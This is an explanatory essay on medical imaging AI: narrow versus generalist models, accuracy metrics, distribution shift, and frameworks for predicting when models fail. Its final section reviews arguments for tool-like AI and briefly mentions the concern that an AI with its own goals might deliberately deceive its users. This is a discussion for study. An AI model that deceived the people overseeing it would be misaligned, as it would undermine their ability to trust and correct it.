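# Do generalist medical imaging models fail less predictably than narrow specialist tools?

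## Narrow and generalist imaging models

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT and MRI scans, microscope slides, photographs of the skin and retina, and other images doctors use for diagnosis. Some programs estimate the probability that a disease is present, some outline an organ or a tumour, and some now write text. Radiology buys more of this software than any other specialty. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared over 530 radiology algorithms by 2025.

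The first generation of these programs was narrow. A narrow model is trained and offered only for one imaging task or a short, fixed list of findings. A generalist model serves many imaging tasks, whether it answers from a fixed list or in free text. The case for generalist models is mostly about coverage. Agrawal, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pillar-0*, point out that a detector for lung nodules or brain haemorrhage helps with only a small fraction of a radiologist's work, because the radiologist has to look for everything that might be wrong in the scan. The safety worry is that someone can list in advance the few ways a single-task program might fail, but nobody can do this for a program with hundreds of tasks. How far this worry is justified depends partly on what "generalist" means, and people use the word in several ways.

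### From labelled images to a yes or no

A narrow detector might look only for pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can make it collapse. To build one, developers collect chest X-rays and label each one "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax", either by asking radiologists or by running a program over the existing reports. They then use these X-rays to train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the parameters so that scores rise on the positive X-rays and fall on the negative ones. The network has usually been trained on other images first. For example, the conventional model in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, a widely used design called DenseNet-121, was trained on ordinary photographs before its developers trained it on chest X-rays.

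Someone has to choose the threshold above which a detector's score counts as a "yes". This threshold is called the operating point. Suppose two films with a pneumothorax score 0.9 and 0.4, and three films without one score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.35, the detector flags both films with a pneumothorax, so its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it flags) is 100%. It also flags one of the three films without one, so its specificity (the share of healthy cases it does not flag) is 67%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increases specificity to 100% but lowers sensitivity to 50%.

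The AUC, or area under the curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy film in which the diseased film scores higher. The five films make six such pairs, and the diseased film scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Papers also call it AUROC, and some multiply it by 100.

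RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* gives test results for BriefCase, a product that flags suspected pneumothorax, on 619 chest X-rays, of which 139 showed the condition. Sensitivity was 94.2% and specificity 90.8%, with an AUC of 0.969. The tool caught 131 cases, missed 8 and raised 44 false alarms. A doctor who receives a flag needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the flag is right. In the test it was 131 out of 175, or 75%, but this figure depends on how common the condition is, and more than a fifth of the test X-rays showed a pneumothorax. In a hospital where 20 X-rays in every 1,000 do, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 19 correct flags and 90 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 17%.

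Programs that outline parts of an image need another measure, the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the program's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If the expert marks 100 pixels, the program marks 80 and they share 60, the score is 120/180, or 0.67. The same formula applied to whole films gives the F1 score, which many papers on broad models use. BriefCase's F1 score would be 0.83, which is twice its 131 correct flags divided by the sum of the 175 films it flagged and the 139 diseased films.

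### Building and adapting a foundation model

A foundation model is one that learns from broad data and that developers can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The term and this definition come from Stanford, and *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, uses the same definition. Most of the learning needs no hand-made labels. In one common method, developers hide parts of each image and train the network to fill them in. In another, called contrastive learning, they pair each image with its written report and train two networks, one for images and one for text, so that matching pairs end up close together and mismatched pairs far apart. Both methods produce an encoder, which turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the image. Models that handle images and text together are called vision-language models, or VLMs.

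An embedding is no diagnosis, so developers have to adapt the model, and there are three main ways to do it.

Zero-shot prompting takes the least work, because it uses words in place of training examples. *Vision-Language Modelling For Radiological Imaging and Reports In The Low Data Regime* (2023) gives a simple version. For each condition X, the researchers encode two phrases, "X remains visible" and "There is no evidence of X", and measure how close the image lies to each. The softmax formula then turns the two similarities into a score. Similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give a score of e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^0.2), or about 0.60. Nobody labels a film for the task, although the reports used in pretraining will have mentioned the condition. Google Research and Google DeepMind tried a similar method with MedSigLIP, the image encoder described in their *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025),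 and got an AUC of 0.862 for pneumothorax.

A linear classifier on frozen features takes a little more work than prompting. The developers leave the encoder unchanged, run labelled images through it, and fit one weight for each number in the embedding, plus a constant. The score is the weighted sum, converted to a value between 0 and 1. The gain over prompting varies a good deal. For grading diabetic eye disease, the *MedGemma Technical Report* gives an AUC of 0.759 with prompts and 0.857 with a linear classifier. For invasive breast cancer on tissue slides, the two AUCs were almost equal, at 0.933 and 0.930 respectively.

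Fine-tuning goes further and changes the encoder itself, by training either all of its parameters or, to save computation, a small added set. Google's team fine-tuned MedGemma, a model that takes images and text and answers in text, on a public set of labelled films, with pneumothorax detection posed as a multiple-choice question. Its F1 score rose from 59.7 to 71.5 out of 100, just below the 72.5 that UniChest, an earlier chest X-ray model, had reached after its own fine-tuning. These scores measure accuracy and don't show whether anyone could have predicted which films the models would get wrong.

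A foundation model that developers fine-tune and sell for pneumothorax is in practice a narrow model, because "foundation" describes how a model was built and "generalist" describes what it is used for. Its origin still matters. If the encoder discards a faint sign of disease, every classifier built on it loses that sign too, and the classifier's developers may be unable to fix this. For example, outsiders could use the chest X-ray foundation model in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* only through an interface that took in images and returned features, so they could not update the encoder.

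### Three kinds of breadth

Arguments about generalist models often conflate the number of tasks a model serves, the variety of its training data, and the form of its output, but existing models combine these in almost any way.

Agrawal and colleagues' Pillar-0 scores 366 findings on CT and breast MRI, with a separate linear classifier for each, but its roughly 155,000 pretraining scans all came from one academic centre. The chest X-ray model in *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method* covers only 26 diagnoses, but its 795,055 films came from China, the United States, Brazil and Vietnam. The emergency-department tool in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* only writes free-text reports, using a chest film and the patient's most recent earlier one.

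| Model | Tasks | Training images | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar-0 | 366 findings, CT and breast MRI | One academic centre | One score per finding |
| 26-diagnosis model | 26 diagnoses, chest X-ray | Four countries | Fixed list |
| Emergency-department report writer | Reports on chest X-rays | 900,000 chest X-rays | Free text |
| MedGemma | Many, across radiology, pathology, skin and eye | Mixed, mostly tissue slides | Free text |

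MedGemma seems broad in every respect except where its training images came from. Its encoder was trained on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, but 32.6 million of those were small patches of tissue slides. Its chest X-rays all came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection supplied by one Boston hospital. The four-country model, though limited to 26 fixed answers, was therefore trained on chest X-rays from a wider range of places than MedGemma, which can also discuss a rash.

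The three kinds of breadth affect failure differently. Covering more tasks requires more testing, since each of 366 findings has its own sensitivity and specificity, and a good average can hide poor results on a single finding. Varied training data should help when the patients or machines change. Free-text output changes what counts as an error. Alfattni (2026) notes in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* that evaluators of a model that writes must check facts, omissions, expressions of uncertainty and whether the words match the image, as well as the usual classification scores. Evidence that a free-text chatbot fails erratically therefore does not show that Pillar-0 does.

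### One chest X-ray, three systems

The *MedGemma Technical Report* includes a chest X-ray that is a useful test case. The radiologist's summary describes a moderately large left pneumothorax with some fluid in it, a left lung that has not fully expanded, and several nodules in the right lung that are probably metastases (cancer that has spread from elsewhere).

A single-finding detector would give one piece of information about this patient. Innolitics' *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System* describes a tool that takes a chest X-ray of a patient aged 22 or older, shot with the beam passing from back to front, and flags the whole case, which moves the film up the radiologist's worklist. It does not mark where the air is. If it works, the patient gets seen sooner. It will miss the nodules every time because it isn't designed to detect them, which is a serious but entirely foreseeable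 limitation. Input requirements differ between products. According to its FDA file, SmartChest, which looks for pneumothorax and for fluid around the lung, also accepts front-to-back films and patients from the age of 18.

Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes Chest XRay, a detector built on a foundation model. It locates four categories of finding on a chest film: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities of the central chest, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs. On this film it should mark the left side for the air and fluid and the right side for the nodules. It cannot add a fifth category, however broadly its makers trained the underlying model. It can miss a finding, mark one that is absent, or mark the wrong place, and testers can count each of these errors.

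A general-purpose chatbot, a generalist model trained mostly on non-medical data, takes the film and a typed question. It will also accept a child's film, a phone photograph of a screen, or a picture of a dog. The wording of the prompt can affect performance, so Google's testers gave the general models they compared a role, such as "You are a helpful radiology assistant", because this could improve their scores. The chatbot answers in prose, and what it covers depends on the question.

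MedGemma works through the same kind of exchange, although it has had extra medical training. When testers asked it to describe the findings on this film succinctly, it reported a large left pneumothorax with a chest tube in place, a possible nodule in the right upper lung, a normal heart and no fluid in the lungs. The main finding is correct, but the answer mentions one possible nodule instead of several and omits the fluid alongside the trapped air. The chest tube is harder to judge, because the radiologist's summary does not mention one, and a summary may leave out equipment that the full report covers. A single example chosen by the developers cannot give an error rate, but it shows how a mostly correct free-text answer can contain an omission, an understatement and a claim that the reader has to check against the image.

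The second and third forms are already becoming harder to tell apart. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), Aidoc's First Read drafts report text from chest films, so it combines free text with a restricted input. From the other direction, the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that adds boxes that locate anatomy, comparison of chest films over time, and support for whole CT and MRI volumes instead of single slices.

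### What "specialist" means

The word "specialist" causes more confusion in this literature than "generalist" does. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Super-Generalist*, use it for narrow models that learn a specific task, such as outlining tumours, from detailed annotations. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, use it for vision-language models pretrained mainly on medical data. They class MedGemma as a specialist, although it covers four branches of medicine. Zhang and colleagues list Merlin, a Stanford model trained on abdominal CT scans and their reports, as a generalist, but it would be a specialist by Zhong and colleagues' definition.

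Zhong and colleagues compared 18 models on 12 datasets and found that general-purpose models, after light adaptation, often matched or beat specialist models used without adaptation. These specialists were broad models trained mainly on medical data, so "medical-pretrained" is a safer name for them, with "narrow" reserved for tools that do one job. The study measured accuracy, not how predictably models fail, and it does not show how either group would compare with a narrow tool such as a pneumothorax detector.

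### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. There are several kinds, and they harm the model's performance in different ways.

Images may look different from centre to centre. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* describes how colours vary because laboratories use different staining protocols and slide scanners. In the five-film example above, with the threshold at 0.35, suppose a new X-ray machine lowers every score by 0.1. The diseased film that scored 0.4 now scores 0.3 and goes unflagged, so sensitivity falls from 100% to 50%. The AUC stays at 0.83 because the order of the films has not changed, so a hospital that looked only at the AUC would miss the drop in sensitivity.

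The share of sick patients may differ, which cut BriefCase's positive predictive value from 75% to 17% in the example above. The meaning of the labels may also differ. The *MedGemma Technical Report* tests MedGemma on two sets of films from MIMIC-CXR, for the same five conditions. The average F1 was 88.9 on the set where radiologists had settled the labels and the testers left out missing and uncertain ones. It was 40.5 on the set where the testers kept the original labels and counted missing or uncertain ones as negative. The films also differ between the sets, so labelling may not explain the whole gap, but either score alone would give a misleading picture of the model.

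Finally, the disease or the type of image may be new to the model. What counts as new depends on the training data. For a narrow model, somebody at least has a list of the training images, but the data behind broad models are often obscure. The Stanford CT scans on which Agrawal and colleagues tested Pillar-0 were an external test for Pillar-0 but not for Merlin, whose developers had trained it on scans from the same collection. Zhong and colleagues treat CT and X-ray as familiar to a model such as MedGemma and certain rare retinal scans as unfamiliar. For general-purpose models they treat all medical images as unfamiliar, partly because the companies disclose only some of the training data. They acknowledge that this is a convention and that they cannot rule out that the test images were in a model's pretraining data.

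Carey, in *Experts propose generalist radiology AI framework*, reports on a commentary by Siddhant Dogra of New York University and colleagues, who think generalist models could adapt better than narrow ones when the data drift, because a user can show them a few new examples instead of retraining them. The commentary gives no measurements to support this. Adapting this way also depends on someone noticing the drift, and Dogra and colleagues accept that hospitals would still have to monitor for it.

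## What it means for a failure to be predictable

A failure is predictable if somebody could have known from the information available beforehand that this scan, or this kind of scan, was likely to go wrong, whereas monitoring finds failures after they have happened. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) formalises predictability for AI in general, using the example of six self-driving cars that each complete 62.5% of their journeys. One fails on winding roads, another fails in fog, and two more fail on particular mixtures of bends and fog. For the last two, the road and weather do little to predict failure. All six are equally accurate, but a passenger can tell in advance which journeys to avoid with only some of them.

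### What to predict, and who predicts it

Predicting failure means forecasting a result's validity, which is whether it will be good enough by some chosen measure. For example, someone can forecast whether a radiology report will miss a fracture without predicting the report's wording. The measure could count every error or only errors that would change treatment, and a model's failures may be predictable by one measure but not the other.

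Zhou and colleagues call whatever makes the forecast an assessor. It can be a person, the model itself (through the confidence it attaches to an answer), or a separate program trained on a record of the model's successes and failures. Some assessors use only the case, before the model runs, while others also use the model's answer. One assessor program forecast whether four versions of GPT-3, an early language model, would succeed at reformatting data. Refusing every task that the program gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

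Suppose an assessor f gives a probability f(x) that the model will be right on case x, and let v be 1 if the model turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. The penalty for the forecast is (f(x) − v)², so a forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the model succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The average penalty is the Brier score. In simplified form, the unpredictability of a model is

U = the minimum, over all f in F, of the average of (f(x) − v)²

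where F is the set of assessors under consideration. If F contains only assessors that know the weather, the car that fails on winding roads has a high U. Add assessors that know the route and U drops, though nothing about the car has changed. U also depends on the mix of cases and on what counts as right.

### Two models and 1,000 scans

Suppose a hospital tests two models on the same 1,000 scans, 150 of which came from portable machines. Model A gets 100 scans wrong, and 90 of these are portable scans. Model B gets 50 wrong, spread evenly across portable and fixed machines.

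| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 150 portable scans | 90 | 7.5 on average |
| Errors on the other 850 scans | 10 | 42.5 on average |
| Error rate on all 1,000 scans | 10% | 5% |
| Error rate on the rest if a person reads the portable scans | 1.2% | 5% |

B makes half as many errors as A overall, but if a person reads the portable scans, A makes about a quarter as many errors as B on the rest. The person will make mistakes too, but A with this help still makes fewer errors than B alone as long as the person gets fewer than 40 of the 150 portable scans wrong, or about 27%. If the hospital has nobody to read those scans, it can't take advantage of the pattern in A's errors, and B is the better choice. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison between a car that often misses pedestrians at night and a generally better one that fails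 at random.

The Brier score barely reflects the difference between A and B. Given only the type of machine, the best assessor would forecast a 40% chance of success for A on portable scans and 98.8% on the others, for a score of 0.046. For B it would forecast 95% on every scan and score 0.048, almost as well, even though identical forecasts can't identify which scans to check. B's errors are rare, so a constant high forecast is seldom far off. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that Brier scores are awkward to compare between models of different accuracy for this reason. A better test is how much the score improves when the assessor is given the machine type. A's score falls from 0.090 to 0.046, while B's doesn't change. Ranking scans by risk of error using machine type alone gives an AUC of 0.92 for A and 0.5, no better than chance, for B.

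Zhou and colleagues run into a related problem in their own example, a program that sends complaints to one of five departments at random. The program is right 20% of the time, and they also put its predictability at 20%, where predictability is the chance that the best assessor correctly forecasts success or failure. But an assessor that always forecast failure would be right 80% of the time.

### The valid operating range

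The valid operating range is the set of cases where people know, before using a system, that they can rely on it. Zhou and colleagues call it the "validity envelope" and define it as the largest set of cases for which the expected success rate is above a chosen level and the forecasts of success are off by no more than a chosen amount. Pacchiardi and colleagues measure a similar quantity, the share of cases an assessor can accept while the error rate stays within a set tolerance. With machine type as the only information, the two models compare as follows.

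| Highest acceptable error rate | Scans model A can keep | Scans model B can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 100% |
| 6% | 85% | 100% |
| 2% | 85% | None |
| 1% | None | None |

Which model has the wider range depends on how many errors the hospital will accept. Pacchiardi and colleagues found the same with real systems when they tested 41 language models on exam-style questions, where the ranking of the models changed with the tolerated error rate. Their assessors used only the text of the question. Most were little better than guessing, and the best had an AUC of about 0.7. The share of questions the assessors could let through dropped sharply as the tolerated error rate went from 20% to 10%, and was close to zero below 5%. The study did not involve medical images, but its results are a warning for medicine, where tolerances are often strict.

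Real imaging data are also messier than the example. *Deep learning computer-aided detection system for pneumonia in febrile neutropenia patients* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2021) tested a commercial narrow model, Lunit INSIGHT CXR 2, on 525 chest X-rays from patients with fever and very low white-cell counts. Specificity was 79.5% on films from a fixed machine and 63.3% on portable films, while sensitivity and AUC barely differed. Counting both misses and false alarms, the model was wrong on 19% of the fixed films and 30% of the portable ones. This pattern is of limited use for deciding which films a person should read. Portable films made up 72% of the total, so passing them all to a person would remove most of the tool's work and still leave a 19% error rate on the rest. A separate threshold for portable films might help more. The study measured one narrow model's accuracy in different groups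 and included no generalist model for comparison.

Engineers record operating ranges in an "operational design domain", a list of the conditions a system is designed for. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, describes a model that inspects photographs of welds. Experts set limits on the image's brightness and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 millimetres. A program can check these limits before the model runs. Meeting them doesn't guarantee a right answer, so somebody still has to test how well the model performs within them.

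This kind of list is fairly easy to write for a pneumothorax detector that accepts only back-to-front films of adults. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that experts usually write the list by hand early in development. This works when they understand the system and its surroundings well, but it gets harder as these become more complex. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the method from vehicles to broader systems, including models that handle several kinds of input. For imaging, *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) recommends specifying the patients, type of scan, organ system and clinical decision each time. A model such as Pillar-0, which covers 366 findings, could then need hundreds of separate ranges, since conditions that cause errors on one finding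 may not affect another.

### Six questions

People who call a model unpredictable may have any of six different complaints in mind.

1. Can anyone locate the failures in advance? For model A they can, because most of its failures are on portable scans.
2. When the cases change, does the loss follow a known pattern? A hospital that expects a new machine to bring more false alarms but no more misses can prepare for it.
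3. Does confidence fall when the model is wrong? If it does, the model's own scores can pick out cases to check, even when nobody can describe what those cases have in common.
4. Does the same case get the same answer? A chatbot may report a nodule on one run and leave it out on the next.
5. Is the range of possible errors limited? A detector that only flags films can miss a case or raise a false alarm, whereas a report writer can also invent a chest tube.
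6. Can a person notice the error? An outline that spills out of the prostate is plain to see, but a missed nodule leaves nothing on the screen to prompt a second look.

A model's failures can be predictable in one way and not another. Model A might be fully confident in all 90 of its errors on portable scans, in which case the hospital could locate the errors but the model's confidence scores would give no warning. A model with few possible outputs can also fail for many different reasons. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a useful working rule that two errors count as one failure mode if the same concrete measure would catch or prevent both. "Be more careful" does not qualify as a measure. By this rule, A's 90 errors on portable scans are one failure mode, since sending those scans to a person would address them all. B's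 50 errors could be 50 modes, even if each is a simple miss or false alarm.

Predictability can also differ between tasks within one generalist model. *Context Matters* (2026) studies models that outline whatever structure the user shows them in worked examples. The researchers trained a classifier to forecast when the outlines would fail, and its AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 across four sets of images. For the femur on hip X-rays, the AUC rose from 0.60 with one worked example to 0.92 with 32, but for the pelvis it fell towards chance as the number of examples grew. Unusually, the study measured predictability directly, but it gives no figures for a narrow model on the same images.

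### Hard cases

Zhou and colleagues count a system that is always wrong as perfectly predictable. A pneumothorax detector that was always wrong would even be useful, because the hospital could reverse every answer. A model that always picks the wrong diagnosis from a list of 26 is just as predictable but much less useful, since ruling out one diagnosis leaves 25 others. Zhou and colleagues therefore want predictability weighed together with accuracy, not maximised by itself.

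A failure is predictable only if it follows a pattern in something the observer can know without already having the right answer, such as the type of machine that took the film. Simple behaviour doesn't guarantee this. A detector that answers "no pneumothorax" to every film is 98% accurate if 20 films in 1,000 show the condition. Its answer never varies, and it is wrong only when there is a pneumothorax. But nobody can use that rule to predict its failures without first diagnosing the film, which is what the detector was supposed to do.

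Suppose a model errs on one scan in 1,000, with no pattern. Nobody can predict which scans it will get wrong, but a hospital that reads 50,000 scans a year can expect about 50 errors and decide whether that is acceptable. At a tolerance of 1%, the valid operating range covers every scan. This model is clearly better than A, which errs on 1.2% of scans even after a person has taken the portable ones. Zhou and colleagues argue for putting predictability ahead of performance, but a hospital that chose A for its clearer pattern would end up with more errors. A test on 1,000 scans would turn up about one error, though, which is far too few to show whether a pattern exists. If the errors do cluster in a rare group of patients, the error rate will be higher at any hospital that sees many of them.

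Consistency is easy to confuse with pattern. If model B has fixed parameters and no random step, it will give the same file the same score every time, and its errors can still be scattered across scans for no visible reason. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure consistency by putting the same question to a model at least 30 times in most of their tests. They split its error into bias, the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, the part that changes:

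error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is due to variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1. Because this is a share, a model can make fewer errors while the errors it still makes become less consistent. Larger versions of Qwen3, a family of language models, made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the data for the hardest questions were noisy. These were text questions, so the results don't show how models behave on scans. One advantage of inconsistent errors is that repeating the question may expose them, which it can't do for an error that is the same every time.

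Predicting which cases are hard is also different from predicting which attempt will fail. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examined programs that predict when AI coding agents will fail. A score based only on each problem's difficulty reached an AUC of 0.92, because nearly all the comparisons behind that figure were between different problems. Such a score may be enough for a hospital that just wants to send hard scans to a person, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between two reports a chatbot wrote about the same scan.

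### Predictable to whom

The set F in the formula is what a particular observer knows and can work out, and people involved with an imaging model know very different things.

The developer can look inside the model. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) describes how to train a classifier to predict when a program that outlines tumours will fail. The classifier is trained on the program's internal features, using images on which experts have already marked the correct outlines. However, the developer usually doesn't know the hospital's patients, its machines, or what its staff do with the output.

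A hospital knows all of that, and it may still be able to forecast failures even though it often has no access to the model's internals. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) proposes two scores that need only the image, the finished outline and a reference set of labelled examples. Each score measures how far the new case lies from the reference set, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. On prostate and hippocampus MRI from several sites, the scores ranked cases by risk of failure about as well as methods that need more computation or access to several models' predictions. A hospital can also compare error rates in its own records if it later learns the right diagnoses, but it has to choose the right comparison. In Hwang and colleagues' data, the patient's age separated right from wrong answers better than the type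 of machine did, with errors on 36% of films from patients aged 60 or over and 19% of films from younger patients.

The radiologist can see the scan, the patient's history and perhaps the patient, but only works through cases one at a time. A radiologist using the tool in that study would have seen about four errors in 20 fixed films and six in 20 portable ones, a difference too small to look like a pattern.

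Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well people learn to recognise when an AI is wrong. Online workers decided whether to accept a simulated AI's verdict on objects passing along a production line. They gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and could avoid the risk by having the answer computed for no reward. When the AI failed on one simple class of objects, such as small circles, people gradually learned to override it for that class, and they scored better than when it failed on two separate classes. When it erred on 85% of one class and 15% of everything else, only about half of them made the right choice, and they barely improved with practice. The task was designed so that no worker had expertise in it, so doctors might do better with scans. But the machine pattern in Hwang and colleagues' data, 30% against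 19%, is much weaker than the one these workers failed to learn.

People also misjudge when an AI will succeed. Zhou and colleagues report experiments in which members of the public predicted an AI's successes from how hard the questions seemed to a human. Their average Brier score was about 0.25, the same as answering "50%" every time, while a well-calibrated assessor scored 0.15. Better knowledge of an AI's failures can help people avoid them. In a combat game described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), players who understood when their AI would fail could move their own units to prevent those situations. The medical equivalent might be to repeat a doubtful portable X-ray on the fixed machine.

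Errors that look scattered can turn out to follow a pattern when more information is available. If most of model B's 50 errors came from one software setting that the hospital doesn't record, only someone who could see the setting, such as a developer, would be able to predict them. But anyone who tries enough variables will find one that, by chance, seems to explain 50 errors, so a pattern has to hold up on new scans before a hospital relies on it. Even then, an update to the model can change which cases it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a more accurate version of a model made the human-AI team perform worse, because it failed on cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

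## The safety properties claimed for tool-like AI

Several writers who worry about advanced AI recommend building tool-like AI, which is limited and under human control, instead of autonomous systems with general abilities. A narrow imaging model looks like a good example. If its narrowness makes it safe, hospitals that switch to generalist models may be giving up some of that safety.

Written out in full, the argument for narrow tools has four premises.

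1. A narrow system stays within its task.
2. Because the task is limited, people can test all of it.
3. People therefore know how the system fails before they rely on it, and can contain the failures.
4. People keep the decisions, so an error does harm only if somebody goes along with it.

The best-known advocates of tool-like AI rely on different premises from this list, and some of them accept very general systems as tools.

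### Who defends tool-like AI, and on what grounds

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a charity concerned with the risks of superhuman AI. He used Google Maps to explain the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action, A, would maximise some quantity, P, given a fixed set of data, D. The tool then shows the user the calculation and the alternatives, while the agent carries out A.

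Karnofsky thought that even an AI far more intelligent than people could run as a tool, so this version of the argument needs only the fourth premise. It mainly concerns deception by a system with its own goals. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, and claimed only that there was no reason to expect deliberate deception. The argument therefore doesn't address errors that involve no deception, such as a missed pneumothorax.

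In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a bounded job, including developing new services. The collection can do almost anything, but no single system has to be a general agent. Developers can limit a service's job without limiting its knowledge. A translation program may work better if it has learned a great deal about the world, but its job is still only to translate. DeepHealth's Chest XRay fits this description because it contains a foundation model but reports only four categories of finding. Drexler warns that bounded services could still empower bad actors.

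The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he wants governments to stop companies from building machines that have all three at or above the highest human level. Tool AI covers most other systems, provided that people can control them to a degree that matches their abilities. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre asks that people stay closely involved and keep the important decisions, and that any system acting on its own come with a guarantee limiting what it can do. A guarantee means a stated probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability.

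That standard is also useful for medical claims. BriefCase's reported sensitivity of 94.2% comes from a test on 619 films, which supports the figure for a given hospital only to the extent that those films resemble the hospital's own.

The physicist Max Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that is controllable. Under the safety standard he describes, regulators would forbid the release of a system unless the company could give a quantitative guarantee of control, just as they forbid the release of unproven drugs. Tool AI is therefore controllable by definition, and the dispute is over whether a given system qualifies. Because agency isn't part of the definition, an agent with a good enough guarantee would seem to count as a tool.

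### Is narrow AI predictable by definition?

Aguirre comes closest to the first three premises when comparing narrow AI with ordinary software. Aguirre writes that narrow AI has a predictable scope (the subjects it deals with) and predictable behaviour (the sorts of things it does), but its results can be unpredictable. A top chess program may make a move that no human could have foreseen, but it will only play chess. General-purpose AI can be unpredictable in scope, behaviour and results.

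Aguirre calls predictability "really just another way to define narrow AI". By that definition, no experiment could count against the claim that narrow systems are predictable, because an image classifier that behaved unpredictably would not qualify as narrow. To test whether narrower systems are more predictable, researchers have to measure breadth and predictability separately, for example by counting the tasks a model serves and checking how well an observer can forecast its errors.

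Pillar-0 is a generalist imaging model, but it might count as narrow under Aguirre's definition, which allows narrow AI to cover a "family of tasks". Because Pillar-0 only scores a fixed list of findings, its scope and behaviour are about as predictable as a pneumothorax detector's. The scope and behaviour of a chatbot that takes any image and any question are much harder to predict.

For a patient, though, the results matter most. A doctor may know that a pneumothorax detector only reads chest films and either flags them or doesn't, but can't tell from that whether a particular flag is right. The chess example makes unpredictable results look more harmless than they are. People can't foresee a top program's moves because it plays better than they do, so a surprising move is usually a good one. When a detector's flag surprises a radiologist, it may have found a subtle pneumothorax that the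 radiologist missed, or it may be wrong.

Aguirre concedes that narrow systems, because they are narrow, may have weaknesses that appear in unusual cases or that somebody could exploit. Aguirre's example is self-driving cars. Driving is nominally a narrow task, and relatively small AI systems can do it fairly reliably, but making them reliable enough for a job where errors can kill people takes extensive knowledge of the world.

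This is a problem for the second premise, since a system with one task can still meet an enormous variety of cases. There are 256^10,000 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, and nobody can test more than a minute fraction of them. "Testing all of the task" can only mean testing every kind of case that matters, so the testers have to know what the kinds are. If they haven't thought of portable machines or patients with a rare lung disease, even a large test set may contain too few images from either to reveal a problem.

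As a compromise, Aguirre suggests that developers spend perhaps half their computing budget on broad training and the rest on a narrower range of tasks. Developers who fine-tune a foundation model to find pneumothorax already do something similar. If broad training helps a narrow product handle unusual cases, the safest design for a narrow task may be to train a model broadly before specializing it.

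### General, but not an agent

A medical imaging model can easily be general without being an agent, though people often equate the move from narrow to general AI with the move from tools to agents.

| System | Range of tasks | What happens after the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI ChestSuite XR | One finding | The film moves up the worklist |
| Pillar-0 | 366 findings | The model returns scores |
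| Chatbot shown a scan | Open-ended | The chatbot writes an answer |
| Hypothetical imaging agent | Open-ended | The agent orders a CT scan |

The narrowest system in the table does slightly more on its own than the chatbot does. It moves films up the worklist, which makes other patients wait longer. The chatbot only writes an answer, so it is a tool in Karnofsky's terms, regardless of how many types of scan it can discuss.

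Aguirre's Keep the Future Human similarly allows for "smart and general passive 'oracles'", meaning systems that answer questions and take no action. Its proposed law would make developers strictly liable, without proof of fault, for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of a highly capable and general but passive system would face ordinary fault-based rules. Aguirre thinks such a system would still need careful management, because systems with two of the three properties carry more risk than systems with one. He also expects passive systems to be more predictable than autonomous ones, which would favour a generalist model that only reads scans over one that also acts on them.

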